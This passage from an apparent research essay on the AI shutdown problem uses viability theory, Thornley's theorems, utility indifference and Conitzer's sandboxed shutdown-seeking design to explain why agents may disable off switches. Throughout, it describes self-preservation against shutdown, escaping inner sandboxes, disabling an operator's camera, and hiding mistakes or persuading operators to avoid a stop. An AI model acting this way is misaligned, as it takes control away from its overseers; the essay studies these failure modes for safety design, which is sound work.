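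Suppose an operator could switch this agent off. If it had money in its budget and no damage, it would still be in a safe state just after the switch-off. But if noise can flip the bit while the agent is off, the agent cannot pay for a repair and may eventually leave K. The off state is then inside K but outside the kernel. The argument about the off switch still applies, because a press would take the agent out of the kernel. Premise 1 is therefore stronger than the argument needs. A designer who checks only whether the machine is acceptable at the moment of shutdown can still end up with a machine that has to disable its switch.

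*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses viability theory to supervise software agents, such as ones that approve payments. Its constraint set V limits how far an agent's behaviour drifts from its usual pattern, how differently the agent treats groups of people, and how unstable its monitoring becomes. A supervising program may keep or tighten its thresholds but never loosen them, and it may stop the agent. Marín and Chaudhary then enlarge V to include every state that follows a stop, and prove that the enlarged set has a non-empty kernel, since the supervisor can stop any agent that reaches the edge of V.

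They describe this theorem as deliberately weak. It does not show that an agent can keep running inside V, which would require tightening to work fast enough to offset the drift. It also concerns stops that the supervising program chooses and leaves what happens afterwards to human recovery procedures. Still, it is a published case of a designer counting shutdown as acceptable. This is natural because most of V concerns the agent's conduct towards others, and a stopped agent cannot, for example, approve a fraudulent payment.

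The word "shutdown" covers more than one kind of event. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines a shutdown state as one that the agent cannot escape. A paused robot that only its operator can restart fits this definition, and so does a crushed robot. Only the paused robot remains intact, and the three proposals treat the two cases differently.

| Proposal | Pause that preserves the machine's state | Destruction |
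|---|---|---|
| Candia-Rivera | acceptable, unless a range has a minimum that only a running machine meets | failure |
| Tsiokos | acceptable for as long as no damage occurs | failure |
| Marín and Chaudhary | acceptable | acceptable once the supervisor has stopped the agent |

The entries for Candia-Rivera and Tsiokos apply their constraint sets to being switched off, which the sets were not written to cover. On this reading, a machine under either set could accept being paused but would still have to guard against being scrapped. If the same switch can lead to either outcome and the machine cannot tell which will follow, it must treat every press as the start of its destruction to guarantee viability in the worst case.

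### Two ways to make shutdown acceptable

The simplest change is to add the off states to K. In the four-state example, the kernel then contains all four states, and the machine at P no longer has to disconnect its switch. At D, it may now reconnect a broken switch, which the original guarantee ruled out.

The other change uses a *target*, a set of states where the obligation to remain in K ends. Aubin defines the viability kernel with a target C as the set of states from which the system can stay in K forever or until it reaches C in finite time. With disturbances added, it becomes the largest subset D of K such that

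For every x in D outside C, there is an action u such that, for every disturbance v, g(x, u, v) is in D.

Aubin requires the target to lie inside K, so a designer who wants Off as the target must first add it to K. The deletion procedure then works as before but never deletes a target state. In the four-state example, the kernel and the regulation map for P, R and D are the same as when the designer adds Off to K without making it the target.

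Adding the off states to K and making them a target give different results when something can go wrong after shutdown. Suppose a backup battery preserves the machine's memory for three steps after a press, and losing the memory counts as failure. The operator may restart the machine in time, but is not guaranteed to. If the designer has only added the off states to K, the procedure deletes them one at a time over three rounds, starting with the one where the backup is about to fail. The fourth round deletes R, because a press there now leads to a deleted state. That leaves {P, D}, and the machine must disconnect its switch at P, as in the original example. If the off states are a target, the machine satisfies the requirement at the moment of the press. Losing the memory later does not count as failure, so R stays in the kernel.

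A target therefore protects the off switch more reliably, but it also means that the machine need not prepare for being off. A drone switched off in mid-air has reached its target even if it is about to fall on a crowd. The designer could shrink the target to include "off and on the ground" but not "off and in the air". But then a switch that cuts the power instantly could again break the guarantee during flight, and the drone may have to disable the switch before take-off. A better solution is a switch that makes the drone land and then powers it down. This switch is compatible with the guarantee, provided that the drone cannot cancel the landing.

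### What the machine does with its freedom

Both changes remove the requirement to disconnect, but neither gives the machine a reason to leave the switch alone. The regulation map lists permitted actions without ranking them, so something else must determine whether the machine takes "work" or "disconnect". In a useful machine, that will normally be its task objective.

Suppose that the machine at P has 100 steps of work ahead of it and earns one unit for each step that ends with it still running. If it leaves the switch alone, the operator has a 5% chance of pressing it at each step. The machine's expected reward is then

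> 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18.9.

If the system disconnects the switch, it earns 100 units minus whatever it loses by disconnecting. Disconnecting is the better choice unless that loss exceeds about 81 units. The table shows the same calculation for operators who press the switch less often.

| Chance of a press per step | Expected reward with the switch left alone | Most the machine would give up to disconnect it |
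|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9 | 81.1 |
| 1% | 62.8 | 37.2 |
| 0.1% | 95.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.02% | 99.0 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the operator has only about a 2% chance of pressing the switch at any time during the 100 steps, yet the machine would still give up a whole step's reward to disconnect it. Changing K has replaced an absolute requirement with an incentive of the kind Clark describes, which depends on how likely a press is and how much the machine would lose. This is some improvement, because a designer can now deter disconnection with a large enough penalty, while no penalty would have been enough under the original guarantee.

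### Thornley's first theorem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) derives the incentive from conditions on an agent's preferences, without assuming that the agent adds up rewards. The agent has three available actions. It can *Leave* the shutdown button alone, in which case it expects a press at the next step with probability g. It can try to *Prevent* a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to *Cause* one, which raises it to h. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. The three actions affect only how likely a press is. They use no resources and do not change what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

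Thornley calls a probability distribution over possible histories a *lottery*, where the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. The theorem has six conditions.

- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
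- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: if two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, it is indifferent between them.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: the agent does not mind if probability moves between lotteries that it regards with indifference.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
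- *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Let P be the lottery that follows a press and U the lottery that follows no press. (P here is Thornley's label and has nothing to do with the state P in the four-state example.) Because the agent does not care whether it has tried to interfere, it values P and U the same whichever action came before. Its options therefore amount to the following mixtures, with f < g < h:

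> Prevent: fP + (1 − f)U
>
> Leave: gP + (1 − g)U
>
> Cause: hP + (1 − h)U

An agent that prefers U to P wants U to be as likely as possible, so by Better Chances it reliably chooses Prevent, while an agent that prefers P to U reliably chooses Cause. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with either preference reliably leaves the button alone, so such an agent would do that only if it had some other reason to.

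If a machine's K includes Off, the theorem applies to whatever preferences its task supplies. If the machine prefers running to being off and could jam its switch for one step without losing anything, it would do so. The theorem does not establish that real agents have such preferences. David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a request to stop may itself change what the agent expects from continuing. But if the agent still prefers running after the request, the conclusion follows.

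Two further theorems make it hard to avoid this result by hoping that the agent is indifferent about when it shuts down, or that it will be deterred by what it must give up to influence the button. The second theorem adds *Completeness*, which rules out pairs of options that the agent neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts before shutdown, which gives six possible short histories and six long ones. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer among histories of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short history and a long one, it cannot also be indifferent between that short history and a long one with an extra fact. It can therefore be indifferent between at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long history. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down, so by the first theorem it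 will try to influence whether the button is pressed.

The third theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up to influence whether it is shut down. An agent with even minimal patience will in some cases accept less now for more later. Thornley shows that such an agent will also, in some cases, accept less now to prevent or cause its later shutdown. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Patience also helps make an agent useful, so a designer cannot simply train it away.

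Thornley treats each condition as a place where a designer might intervene. Several are poor candidates. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would handle uncertainty badly. Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button looks more natural, but Thornley worries that "interfering" is a complicated concept and that developers cannot yet inspect a trained system well enough to know that its dislike is sufficiently general and strong. The main alternatives change how the agent values being stopped.

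### Goals that can be satisfied

In the 100-step example, the machine resists shutdown because each extra step brings more reward. A thermostat, by contrast, gains nothing from heating a room that is already warm enough. Roland Pihlakas, who works on AI safety, has claimed that agents with homeostatic goals of this kind are naturally interruptible.

The claim holds for some homeostatic goals and fails for others, depending on what happens to the regulated quantity while the machine is off. A pump that has filled a sealed tank can stop without any loss, because the tank stays full. Ashby's water bath, however, cools when the heater is off. Suppose the bath drops below 36°C five steps after a switch-off, and the controller loses one unit for every step the bath is out of range. If the controller is switched off at the start of a 100-step period, it loses 95 units, so it has nearly as much reason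 to protect itself as the machine that earned a unit per step.

The designer could stop counting losses at the moment of shutdown. The bath would still cool, but the cooling would no longer add to the controller's losses. This may overcorrect. If cold draughts sometimes push the bath out of range while the controller is running, its expected losses are higher when running than when off, so it has a reason to get itself switched off.

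Even in the favourable case of the sealed tank, the pump only scores the same whether it runs or stops. Any small reward for another task breaks the tie, and Candia-Rivera's formula includes such a reward. Bounded goals do limit the stakes. The water-bath controller can lose at most 100 units in 100 steps, so it will not give up more than that to keep its heater on, whereas an agent with an unlimited goal might give up almost anything.

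However, limited stakes make no difference to an agent with a worst-case guarantee. Staying inside K is itself a homeostatic goal, since it requires only that some quantities remain within limits, with no reward for doing better. The four-state machine in its original form had no other goal, and the only action available to it at P was to disconnect its switch. Pihlakas's claim is therefore false for homeostatic goals in general. It needs the further assumption that the goal can still be met while the machine is off.

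### Compensating the agent for a press

Another approach, *utility indifference*, keeps the task reward but cancels the loss from being stopped. Thornley describes a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong that adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function. The term varies so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed.

In the 100-step example, the correction could credit the machine with the reward it would have earned in its remaining steps. If the operator presses the switch after 30 steps, the machine has earned 30 units and receives 70 more. If it leaves the switch alone, it therefore gets 100 units no matter when the operator presses it. If disconnecting the switch reduces its reward by any amount, the machine would end up with less than 100 units, so it leaves the switch alone.

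The machine also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch breaks by accident and repairing it would take one unit of effort, the machine expects 99 units with the repair and 100 without it. If a shortcut saves one unit of effort but happens to cut the cable to the switch, the machine takes the shortcut because it is worth 101 units. Indifference keeps the machine from deliberately attacking the switch, but not from neglecting it or damaging it when that helps with the task.

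In Thornley's terms, these agents violate Option Set Independence. The value they put on being stopped depends on what they could otherwise have had, so their ranking of two outcomes can change with the other options available. Thornley sees some promise in this but adds that Soares and colleagues found various ways in which such agents fail to be shutdownable.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

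Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness instead. The agent prefers one history to another only if both have the same length, meaning that shutdown comes after the same number of steps. For example, it prefers a history with five facts to one of the same length with four. It has no preference between a short history and a long one, however many facts either contains. Adding a fact to one of them does not make the agent prefer it, as it would if the agent were indifferent between the two.

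Under some further conditions, an agent of this kind compares its options separately for each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. In the 100-step example, suppose disconnecting the switch reduces the machine's total by one unit and makes a stop very unlikely, but not impossible, at each step. If the machine runs for 30 steps, it earns 30 units with the switch left alone and 29 with it disconnected. Disconnecting the switch also loses one unit at every other length, so the machine leaves it alone.

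The words "but not impossible" matter because, if disconnecting the switch ruled out any stop, only one length would be possible afterwards, while leaving the switch alone would allow many. The agent would then have no preference between the two and might do either. In practice almost any machine could still stop for some reason at some step, so a designer may be able to set this case aside. But a viability guarantee requires absolute certainty that the agent won't be stopped.

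Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a training method for this pattern of preferences in 2026. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they used deep reinforcement learning in gridworlds, small simulated mazes in which an agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays the end of the game. The reward discouraged the agent from favouring any one length. Cullen and colleagues scored the results on two measures. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the lengths that the agent brings about,

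> −Σ<sub>l</sub> Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. An agent that always produces the same length scores 0, and one that chooses evenly between two lengths scores 1. *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have expected to collect in a game of that length, and averages this over the lengths it brings about. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

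These results show that ordinary training methods can produce the pattern in a simple setting. But when a game could last two steps or five, a neutral agent still pressed the button to delay shutdown about half the time. Because the agent isn't reluctant to run for longer, an off switch must be protected by what the agent would lose by interfering with it, as in the example above.

Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes performance. An agent that can earn more by running for longer often should do so, and a neutral agent ignores this. He compares it to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they are jailed for evasion, which overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses evenly between them collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The neutral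 agent still gets full marks for Usefulness, because that measure only compares it with other ways of playing games of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

The seriousness of the loss depends on what counts as the end of a history. If a flat battery ends the history, the robot that has to return to its charger has no preference between recharging and running down, so it is of little use. If only the operator's command ends the history, a robot with a flat battery receives no reward for the rest of its time, so among histories of equal length it prefers those in which it recharges. The designer can therefore recover much of the lost performance by counting only the operator's command as an end, as long as training can teach the agent to tell being stopped by its operator from stopping for other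 reasons.

### Agents that seek shutdown

The remaining option is to let the agent prefer being off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* mentions a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues with a "death" state that the agent cannot leave, and one way to build an agent that heads for that state. The paper calls such an agent "suicidal" because it shuts down immediately if it can. This agent does not resist its operator, but it does no work either.

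Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to get useful work from an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down, and whose secondary goal is to do its task, by making shutdown hard to reach. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are software enclosures that restrict what it can affect, with a shutdown button between them. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one just weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities could break out and press the button. If they worry about unrestricted access to the web, for example, they can set up a public website that triggers shutdown when the AI visits it. An AI without dangerous abilities cannot reach the button, so its best option is to do its task. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had already discussed similar arrangements, including one that gives the AI access to the button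 in exchange for completing its work.

In viability terms, this replaces "stay in K forever or until you reach the target" with "reach the target". Aubin calls the set of states from which a system can reach the target, staying in K until it does, the *capture basin* of the target. A machine that must reach Off has to guard against an operator who declines to press, rather than against the press that would stop a machine meant to keep running. The four-state machine has no action that switches it off, so there is no running state from which it can guarantee reaching Off. If it could make a press more likely by behaving alarmingly, it would have a reason to do so, as Thornley's theorem predicts for an agent that prefers P to U.

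Conitzer wants the shutdown to be quick and graceful because an AI might otherwise shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. It might also spend its time trying to escape instead of working. Conitzer thinks developers can limit the wasted effort by making it worthwhile for the AI to give up after a short attempt. A harder problem is that people might come to depend on an AI that works well for years and then reaches the shutdown button. To reduce this risk, Conitzer suggests ways out that an AI finds either at once or never.

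Conitzer also sets out what a proof of safety would need to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level such that:

- an AI at or above the lower level can break out of the inner sandbox;
- developers test an AI between the two levels before they try anything more powerful;
- that AI immediately breaks out and presses the button;
- the developers then stop building stronger AI.

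If all these assumptions hold, nobody ever builds an AI at the dangerous level. The proof takes one sentence because the assumptions contain nearly all the difficulty. The third requires the AI to have learned the intended goal, and training an agent to dislike interfering with its button has the same weak point. The fourth depends on how developers behave. If their AI keeps shutting itself down, they could strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI goes back to work, and Conitzer warns that this would make the safety valve pointless.

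## Whether an operator's command is a disturbance

Premise 2 counts the operator's off command as a disturbance. The agent does not choose the command, since the operator holds the switch, but the designer decides whether the guarantee must hold against it.

### What counts as a disturbance

Aubin classifies a system's inputs by whether an identified actor, such as an engineer, commands them. Inputs that such an actor commands are *controls*. Some of the others help to regulate the system, as cultural codes do in a society, and Aubin calls these *regulons*. The rest are disturbances, or *tyches*, which Aubin attributes to an "indifferent, maybe hostile, Nature".

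A deliberate stop command does not fit this account of a disturbance, because the operator is an identified actor who presses the switch to regulate the machine. Read literally, the classification makes the command a control exercised by someone else.

However, the formula for the guaranteed kernel does not depend on what v stands for, and engineers already use it for deliberate inputs. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, study systems of the form

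> x<sub>k+1</sub> = Ax<sub>k</sub> + Bu<sub>k</sub> + w<sub>k</sub>,

where u is the controller's input and w is the disturbance. One of their uses for w is false data that an attacker injects into the control signal. They multiply the set of possible disturbances by a factor α and derive values of α above which no control policy can keep the state within its constraints, even if the system's operator detects the attack.

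Trodden and colleagues treat an attacker as the source of the disturbance w. An attacker is an identified actor with a purpose, so Aubin's wording does not settle in practice whether an operator's command can be a disturbance. But they place the operator on the side of the control u, trying to keep the system safe, whereas Premise 2 puts the operator in the attacker's position.

### Four roles for the same command

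Someone who wants a cooler water bath can pour in cold water or turn down the thermostat. The heater works against the cold water but follows the thermostat, even though the person's goal is the same, because the two inputs enter the system at different places. A designer can give a stop command at least four roles, and the four-state machine shows how much the choice matters.

If the command is a disturbance and Off lies outside K, the machine at P must disconnect its switch, as before.

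If the command is modelled as a *control*, the analyst may choose the operator's input along with the machine's. R then belongs to the kernel because the operator can refrain from pressing. The analyst is therefore assuming that the operator will cooperate in keeping the machine on.

A *reference command* tells a regulator what to aim for, as the thermostat's dial does. If the operator's command is treated this way, K depends on both the machine's state and the operator's latest command. Running is acceptable until the operator orders a stop, and afterwards only being off is acceptable. Suppose a stop order is final. The guarantee must still hold for every command the operator might give, but the result is the reverse of the original. A press in D leaves the machine running when it should be off, so the deletion procedure removes D in the first round. At P, the machine must go to work rather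 than disconnect the switch.

A *change of operating mode* replaces one constraint set with another, as when a driver shifts a car from "drive" to "park". If the machine changes mode only when it receives the stop signal, disconnecting the switch blocks the signal and keeps the machine in its running mode, so D remains acceptable.

| Role of the command | Guaranteed kernel | Actions allowed at P |
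|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | P, D | disconnect |
| Control, with a cooperative operator | P, R, D | work, disconnect |
| Reference command | P, R, Off after a press | work |
| Change of mode when the signal arrives | P, R, D, Off after a press | work, disconnect |

The last two rows also alter premise 1, because they make Off acceptable after a press. This differs from adding Off to K, because stopping without an order still counts as failure, so the machine must guard against a flat battery. The reference command protects the switch only if the model records the operator's order even when the signal never reaches the machine.

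Some engineers already place the operator above the controller. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) does so for inverters, the devices that connect sources such as solar panels to the grid. When equipment degrades, the operator judges how badly, and the controller adjusts its internal reference model. A confidence factor between 0 and 1 represents how reliable the operator's judgement is. This factor suits an estimate, which can be partly right, but not a stop command, because partly carrying out a shutdown is not useful.

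### The case for guarding against every command

The worst-case model has the advantage of requiring no theory of the operator. A designer who excludes some commands or assigns them probabilities has to predict when people will press a stop button, and any error in that prediction weakens the guarantee. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues advise scepticism about assumptions about any component whose work a human operator does (*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, 2014). Collision-avoidance systems commonly guard against every manoeuvre a nearby driver could make, and Tian, Sun and colleagues warn that any narrower model of the driver might be wrong and so compromise safety (*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, 2021).

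The condition "for every disturbance" covers a button press whether it is malicious, carefully considered or accidental. Modelling an operator as a disturbance therefore doesn't imply that they are hostile, and an engineer could model a colleague they trust completely this way.

But stop commands differ from manoeuvres on the road. Neither driver normally wants a crash, so a car that guards against the other driver's worst manoeuvre does not frustrate anything that driver is trying to do. An operator who presses a stop switch, however, is trying to bring about the state that the guarantee rules out, so guarding against every command means ensuring that the operator cannot succeed, even when the relationship is friendly.

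### What rejecting a disturbance means

Ashby described regulation as blocking the effects of disturbances. He imagined a buyer who exposes two water baths to similar disturbances for a day, then compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no information about the heat or cold that reached it. Similarly, passengers in an aircraft with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside.

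If the four-state machine keeps working in D, it stays there whether or not the operator presses the switch. A record of its states would not show whether, or how often, the operator had pressed it. This is perfect regulation by Ashby's standard, but it also means that the operator can no longer use the switch to control whether the machine runs.

The operator loses control only of what K protects. If K requires just that the machine keep running, the operator can still set its speed or choose which room it cleans.

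Ashby also described an arrangement that gives the operator more control. In his game with rows and columns, R can secure a *b* or a *c* as easily as an *a*. If a third party, C, names the letter and R must deliver it, C has complete control of the outcome, because R can cancel whatever D does. Good regulation therefore cancels the operator's commands when the operator is in D's position, but carries them out when the operator is in C's.

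To serve C while resisting D, the regulator needs information from both and must respond to them differently. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a bound on how far any regulator can succeed:

> V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) measure the variety of the essential variables, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. K here is the variety removed by passive buffering and has nothing to do with the constraint set. With eight possible disturbances (3 bits), two responses (1 bit) and no buffering, at least 2 bits remain, which means four different outcomes. Having enough responses is still not sufficient if the regulator cannot tell which one to use.

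### Telling the operator from a fault or an intruder

Suppose a machine loses its main power supply. The main battery may have died, an intruder may have cut the cable, or the operator may have pulled the plug. The machine can switch to a backup supply or shut down. Its designer wants it to survive faults and intruders but stop for the operator, so the designer removes only the operator's commands from the disturbances.

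This works only if the machine can tell the causes apart. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, give an exact condition for a similar problem. They study the software, or harness, that sits between an AI model and the tools it uses. The model proposes an action, and the harness decides whether to carry it out, change it or stop it. The harness sees the proposal a and an observation y, but several hidden states x may be consistent with both. Let S(x, a) be the set of responses that are certain to keep the system in a chosen safe region when the true state is x. A rule without memory can keep the system in that region if and only if, for every y and a that can occur there,

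> ⋂<sub>x</sub> S(x, a) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers every state x in the region that is consistent with y and a. In words, at least one response must be safe for every cause that might lie behind what the harness sees. A response that suits only the most likely cause is not enough.

The machine that has lost power fails this test. A dead battery and an intruder both require the backup supply, while the operator's action requires shutdown, so no single response suits all three. Zhong and Zhu prove that observing the model's proposal restores a safe rule exactly when the observation divides the possible states into groups that each have a common safe response. A stop message signed with the operator's secret key could serve as the observation here. It does not need to distinguish the dead battery from the intruder, because both require the backup supply.

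A thief could use the key to stop the machine, and the operator could lose it. More seriously, the operator may have to unplug the machine without sending a message, perhaps because its receiver has failed. The machine can't distinguish this from a power failure, so its guarantee against power failures requires it to switch to the backup. This defeats the method people tend to fall back on when more sophisticated controls fail. The operator keeps only the ways of stopping the machine that a fault or an intruder could not imitate.

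The designer could instead choose one response for all three causes. If the machine saves its work and shuts down whenever it loses power, it does not need to identify the cause, but anyone who can reach the cable can stop it. The table shows what can go wrong with either response.

| Actual cause | If the machine shuts down | If it switches to the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Dead battery | It interrupts its work needlessly | It responds correctly |
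| Intruder | The intruder can halt it, and perhaps steal it | It responds correctly |
| Operator | It responds correctly | It keeps running against the operator's wishes |

For most machines, rejecting the operator's command is the worst of these mistakes. Someone can usually restart a machine that stopped needlessly, but a machine that keeps running after a stop command may continue the harm that prompted it. A ventilator is an exception, because an unnecessary stop could kill a patient.

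Suppose the designer can estimate the harm H from refusing the operator and the harm L from a needless stop, and the operator caused the power loss with probability q. Shutting down is then better whenever qH > (1 − q)L. If H is 100 times L, the machine should shut down once the chance that the operator is responsible exceeds about 1%. Under a worst-case guarantee against faults, the machine has to switch to its backup as long as a fault remains possible, even if the operator is almost certainly responsible. A learner that ignores all interruptions would not have to identify their causes, but it might also ignore damage to itself.

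### Assuming that nobody presses the switch

The first way to weaken premise 2 is to exclude the command by assumption. The guarantee then becomes "if nobody presses the switch, the machine stays in K". This allows the four-state machine to work with its switch connected. But once somebody presses the switch, the guarantee no longer applies, so it does not ensure that the machine shuts down safely, or even that it shuts down.

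*Reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, makes heavy use of such conditional guarantees. They usually have the form

> assumptions → guarantees.

If a specification says that the guarantees must hold whenever the assumptions do, a program violates it only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, the program could stop serving planes altogether and still meet its specification.

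A program can also meet such a specification by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce such programs. In its example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells. The robot must keep returning to two of the corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps returning to the other two. A tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move away, occupies one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. The obstacle can then no longer return to both of its corners, so the specification no longer requires the robot to return to its own.

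A stop switch could fail in the same way. Suppose the specification is "if the operator keeps inspecting the machine, the machine obeys every stop command". A machine that locked its inspection hatch would make the assumption false, and could then keep running after a stop command and still satisfy the specification.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that the environment must always remain able to meet its recurring obligations. Their algorithm for finding programs that satisfy it has the same asymptotic complexity as the standard one. The requirement would rule out locking the hatch, but it would not protect the switch if the assumption were "no stop command ever takes effect", because disconnecting the switch makes that assumption permanently true. Bloem and colleagues list "Cooperate!" among the goals of a good system, meaning that it should allow or help the environment to fulfil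 the assumptions. Disconnecting the switch would count as helping if the assumption were that no stop command ever takes effect.

Another of their goals is to keep the guarantees as far as possible when the assumptions fail. One version is *k-resilience*, which means that a program keeps its guarantees despite up to k violations of the assumptions between undisturbed periods, provided those periods are long enough for it to recover. This is valuable when the violation is an extra plane, but if each violation is a stop command, the machine has to keep running through k of them, and the designer is again treating the operator as a disturbance.

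After the first press, the designer knows that the assumption was false. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) considers how to revise a specification in such cases. The revised specification requires the system to allow for the newly observed behaviour and, where necessary, weakens the guarantees until a program can meet them. The four-state machine starting at P can keep its original guarantee by disconnecting the switch, so weakening is unnecessary. A designer who wants to keep the switch working has to weaken the guarantee anyway.

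### Limiting when or how often the operator may press

The designer can assume that the operator will use the command only at certain times, only so often or only for certain reasons. These assumptions restrict the operator less than ruling out the command completely, but some of them leave the switch in greater danger.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start with specifications that no program can meet and compute assumptions that make them achievable. They aim for assumptions that constrain only the environment and are as weak as possible. For the four-state machine starting in R, it would be enough to assume that the operator does not press during the first step, but the machine would have to disconnect the switch during that step. The stronger assumption that the operator never presses would let the machine leave the switch connected.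 The weakest sufficient assumption is therefore a poor choice if the aim is to preserve the switch.

Restricting presses to fixed times has a similar effect. Suppose the operator may press only on every tenth step. The machine can work in R for most of the steps in between, but it must disconnect the switch on the ninth. It may reconnect the switch on the tenth, because a press in D has no effect. The switch is then disconnected only when the operator is allowed to use it.

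Limiting the number of presses does not help if one press takes the machine out of K. The limit matters only if the machine can stay in K after a press. For example, a machine with a canceller that works three times can leave its switch connected if the operator may press at most three times, but only because it can cancel every allowed press.

A more promising assumption is that the operator presses the switch only for certain reasons, such as a robot entering a dangerous area. Aubin's framework can express this because it allows the set of possible disturbances to depend on the state. The robot can then guarantee that it keeps running by staying out of the area, without disconnecting its switch. This is close to what most people would want from a stop switch. But if the operator relies on a camera to see where the robot is, the robot could also keep its guarantee by disabling the camera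 and entering the area unseen. The designer will also sometimes fail to foresee a good reason for the operator to stop the robot.

Engineers who model other drivers face the same trade-off. In *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) found no guaranteed safe states for a self-driving car between two cars whose drivers could act adversarially. They found some once they modelled how the driver behind would follow, but they warn that such a model will not always capture human behaviour.

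Tian and colleagues reduce this risk by continually checking their model against the other driver's behaviour. Their safety monitor ignores manoeuvres to which the model gives a very low probability. If the other driver starts to behave unexpectedly, the monitor widens the range of manoeuvres it guards against, up to the full worst case if necessary. In simulations and on recorded traffic, it was less conservative than a monitor that always guarded against the worst case.

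The same method could work badly for a stop switch. If an operator stopped a robot for a reason that the model did not include and later restarted it, the robot would have to guard against a wider range of commands, perhaps by disconnecting the switch. The robot would then be harder to stop, even though the operator had just shown that the model missed a reason for stopping it.

### Giving the command a probability

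The third way to weaken the premise is to replace "for every disturbance" with a required level of confidence. In *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, Doyen and De Lara (2010) define the *stochastic viability kernel* at confidence level β as the set of states from which some rule keeps the system within its constraints until a final time T with probability at least β. If β is 1, this kernel is close to the worst-case kernel, and the two are identical if there are countably many possible sequences of disturbances, each with a positive probability.

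The calculation works backwards from the final time. For a fixed constraint set K, let V(t, x) be the highest achievable probability of staying in K from time t onwards, starting in state x. It is 0 outside K. Inside K, V(T, x) = 1, and at earlier times

> V(t, x) = max<sub>u</sub> E[V(t + 1, g(x, u, v))],

where E is the average over the possible disturbances. The kernel at time t contains the states with V(t, x) ≥ β.

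Suppose the operator of the four-state machine presses the switch with a fixed probability at each step, independently of what happened before. If the machine stays in R for 100 steps with a 1% chance of a press per step, its chance of still running at the end is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a 0.1% chance per step, it is about 90%.

| Chance of a press per step | Chance of still running after 100 steps in R | Most steps allowed in R at β = 90% | Most steps allowed in R at β = 99% |
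|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 105 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1,053 | 100 |

If the machine must last 100 steps in R or D with 90% confidence, it can leave the switch connected throughout when the chance of a press is 0.1% per step. When the chance is 1%, it must disconnect the switch by the tenth step. If the required confidence rises to 99%, it must do so by the tenth step even when the chance is 0.1%. The required confidence therefore limits how long the machine may keep a working switch.

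The budget is the same regardless of how long the guarantee lasts. A machine that must stay in K forever with any fixed confidence above zero can spend only a limited number of steps in R, however rarely the operator presses the switch. A designer who wants the switch to stay connected indefinitely must therefore limit each guarantee to a finite period, such as one working day, and start a new guarantee when it ends.

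Even when the budget allows a working switch, the standard controller may disconnect it. Doyen and De Lara's controller always takes the action with the highest probability of staying within the constraints. At P, that probability is 1 if the machine disconnects the switch and slightly less if it goes to work, so this controller disconnects the switch even if the chance of a press is one in a billion. To benefit from the weaker requirement, the designer has to accept any action that achieves β and choose among them by some other criterion.

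The calculation also assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution, but operators are more likely to stop a machine that is behaving badly. If the model includes this, the machine can stay on by behaving well, but also by hiding its mistakes or persuading the operator not to stop it. The worst-case guarantee gave it little reason to do either. A model with a fixed probability of stopping avoids this incentive only because it leaves out what a stop command may reveal about the machine's behaviour.

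## Treating the operator's command as information

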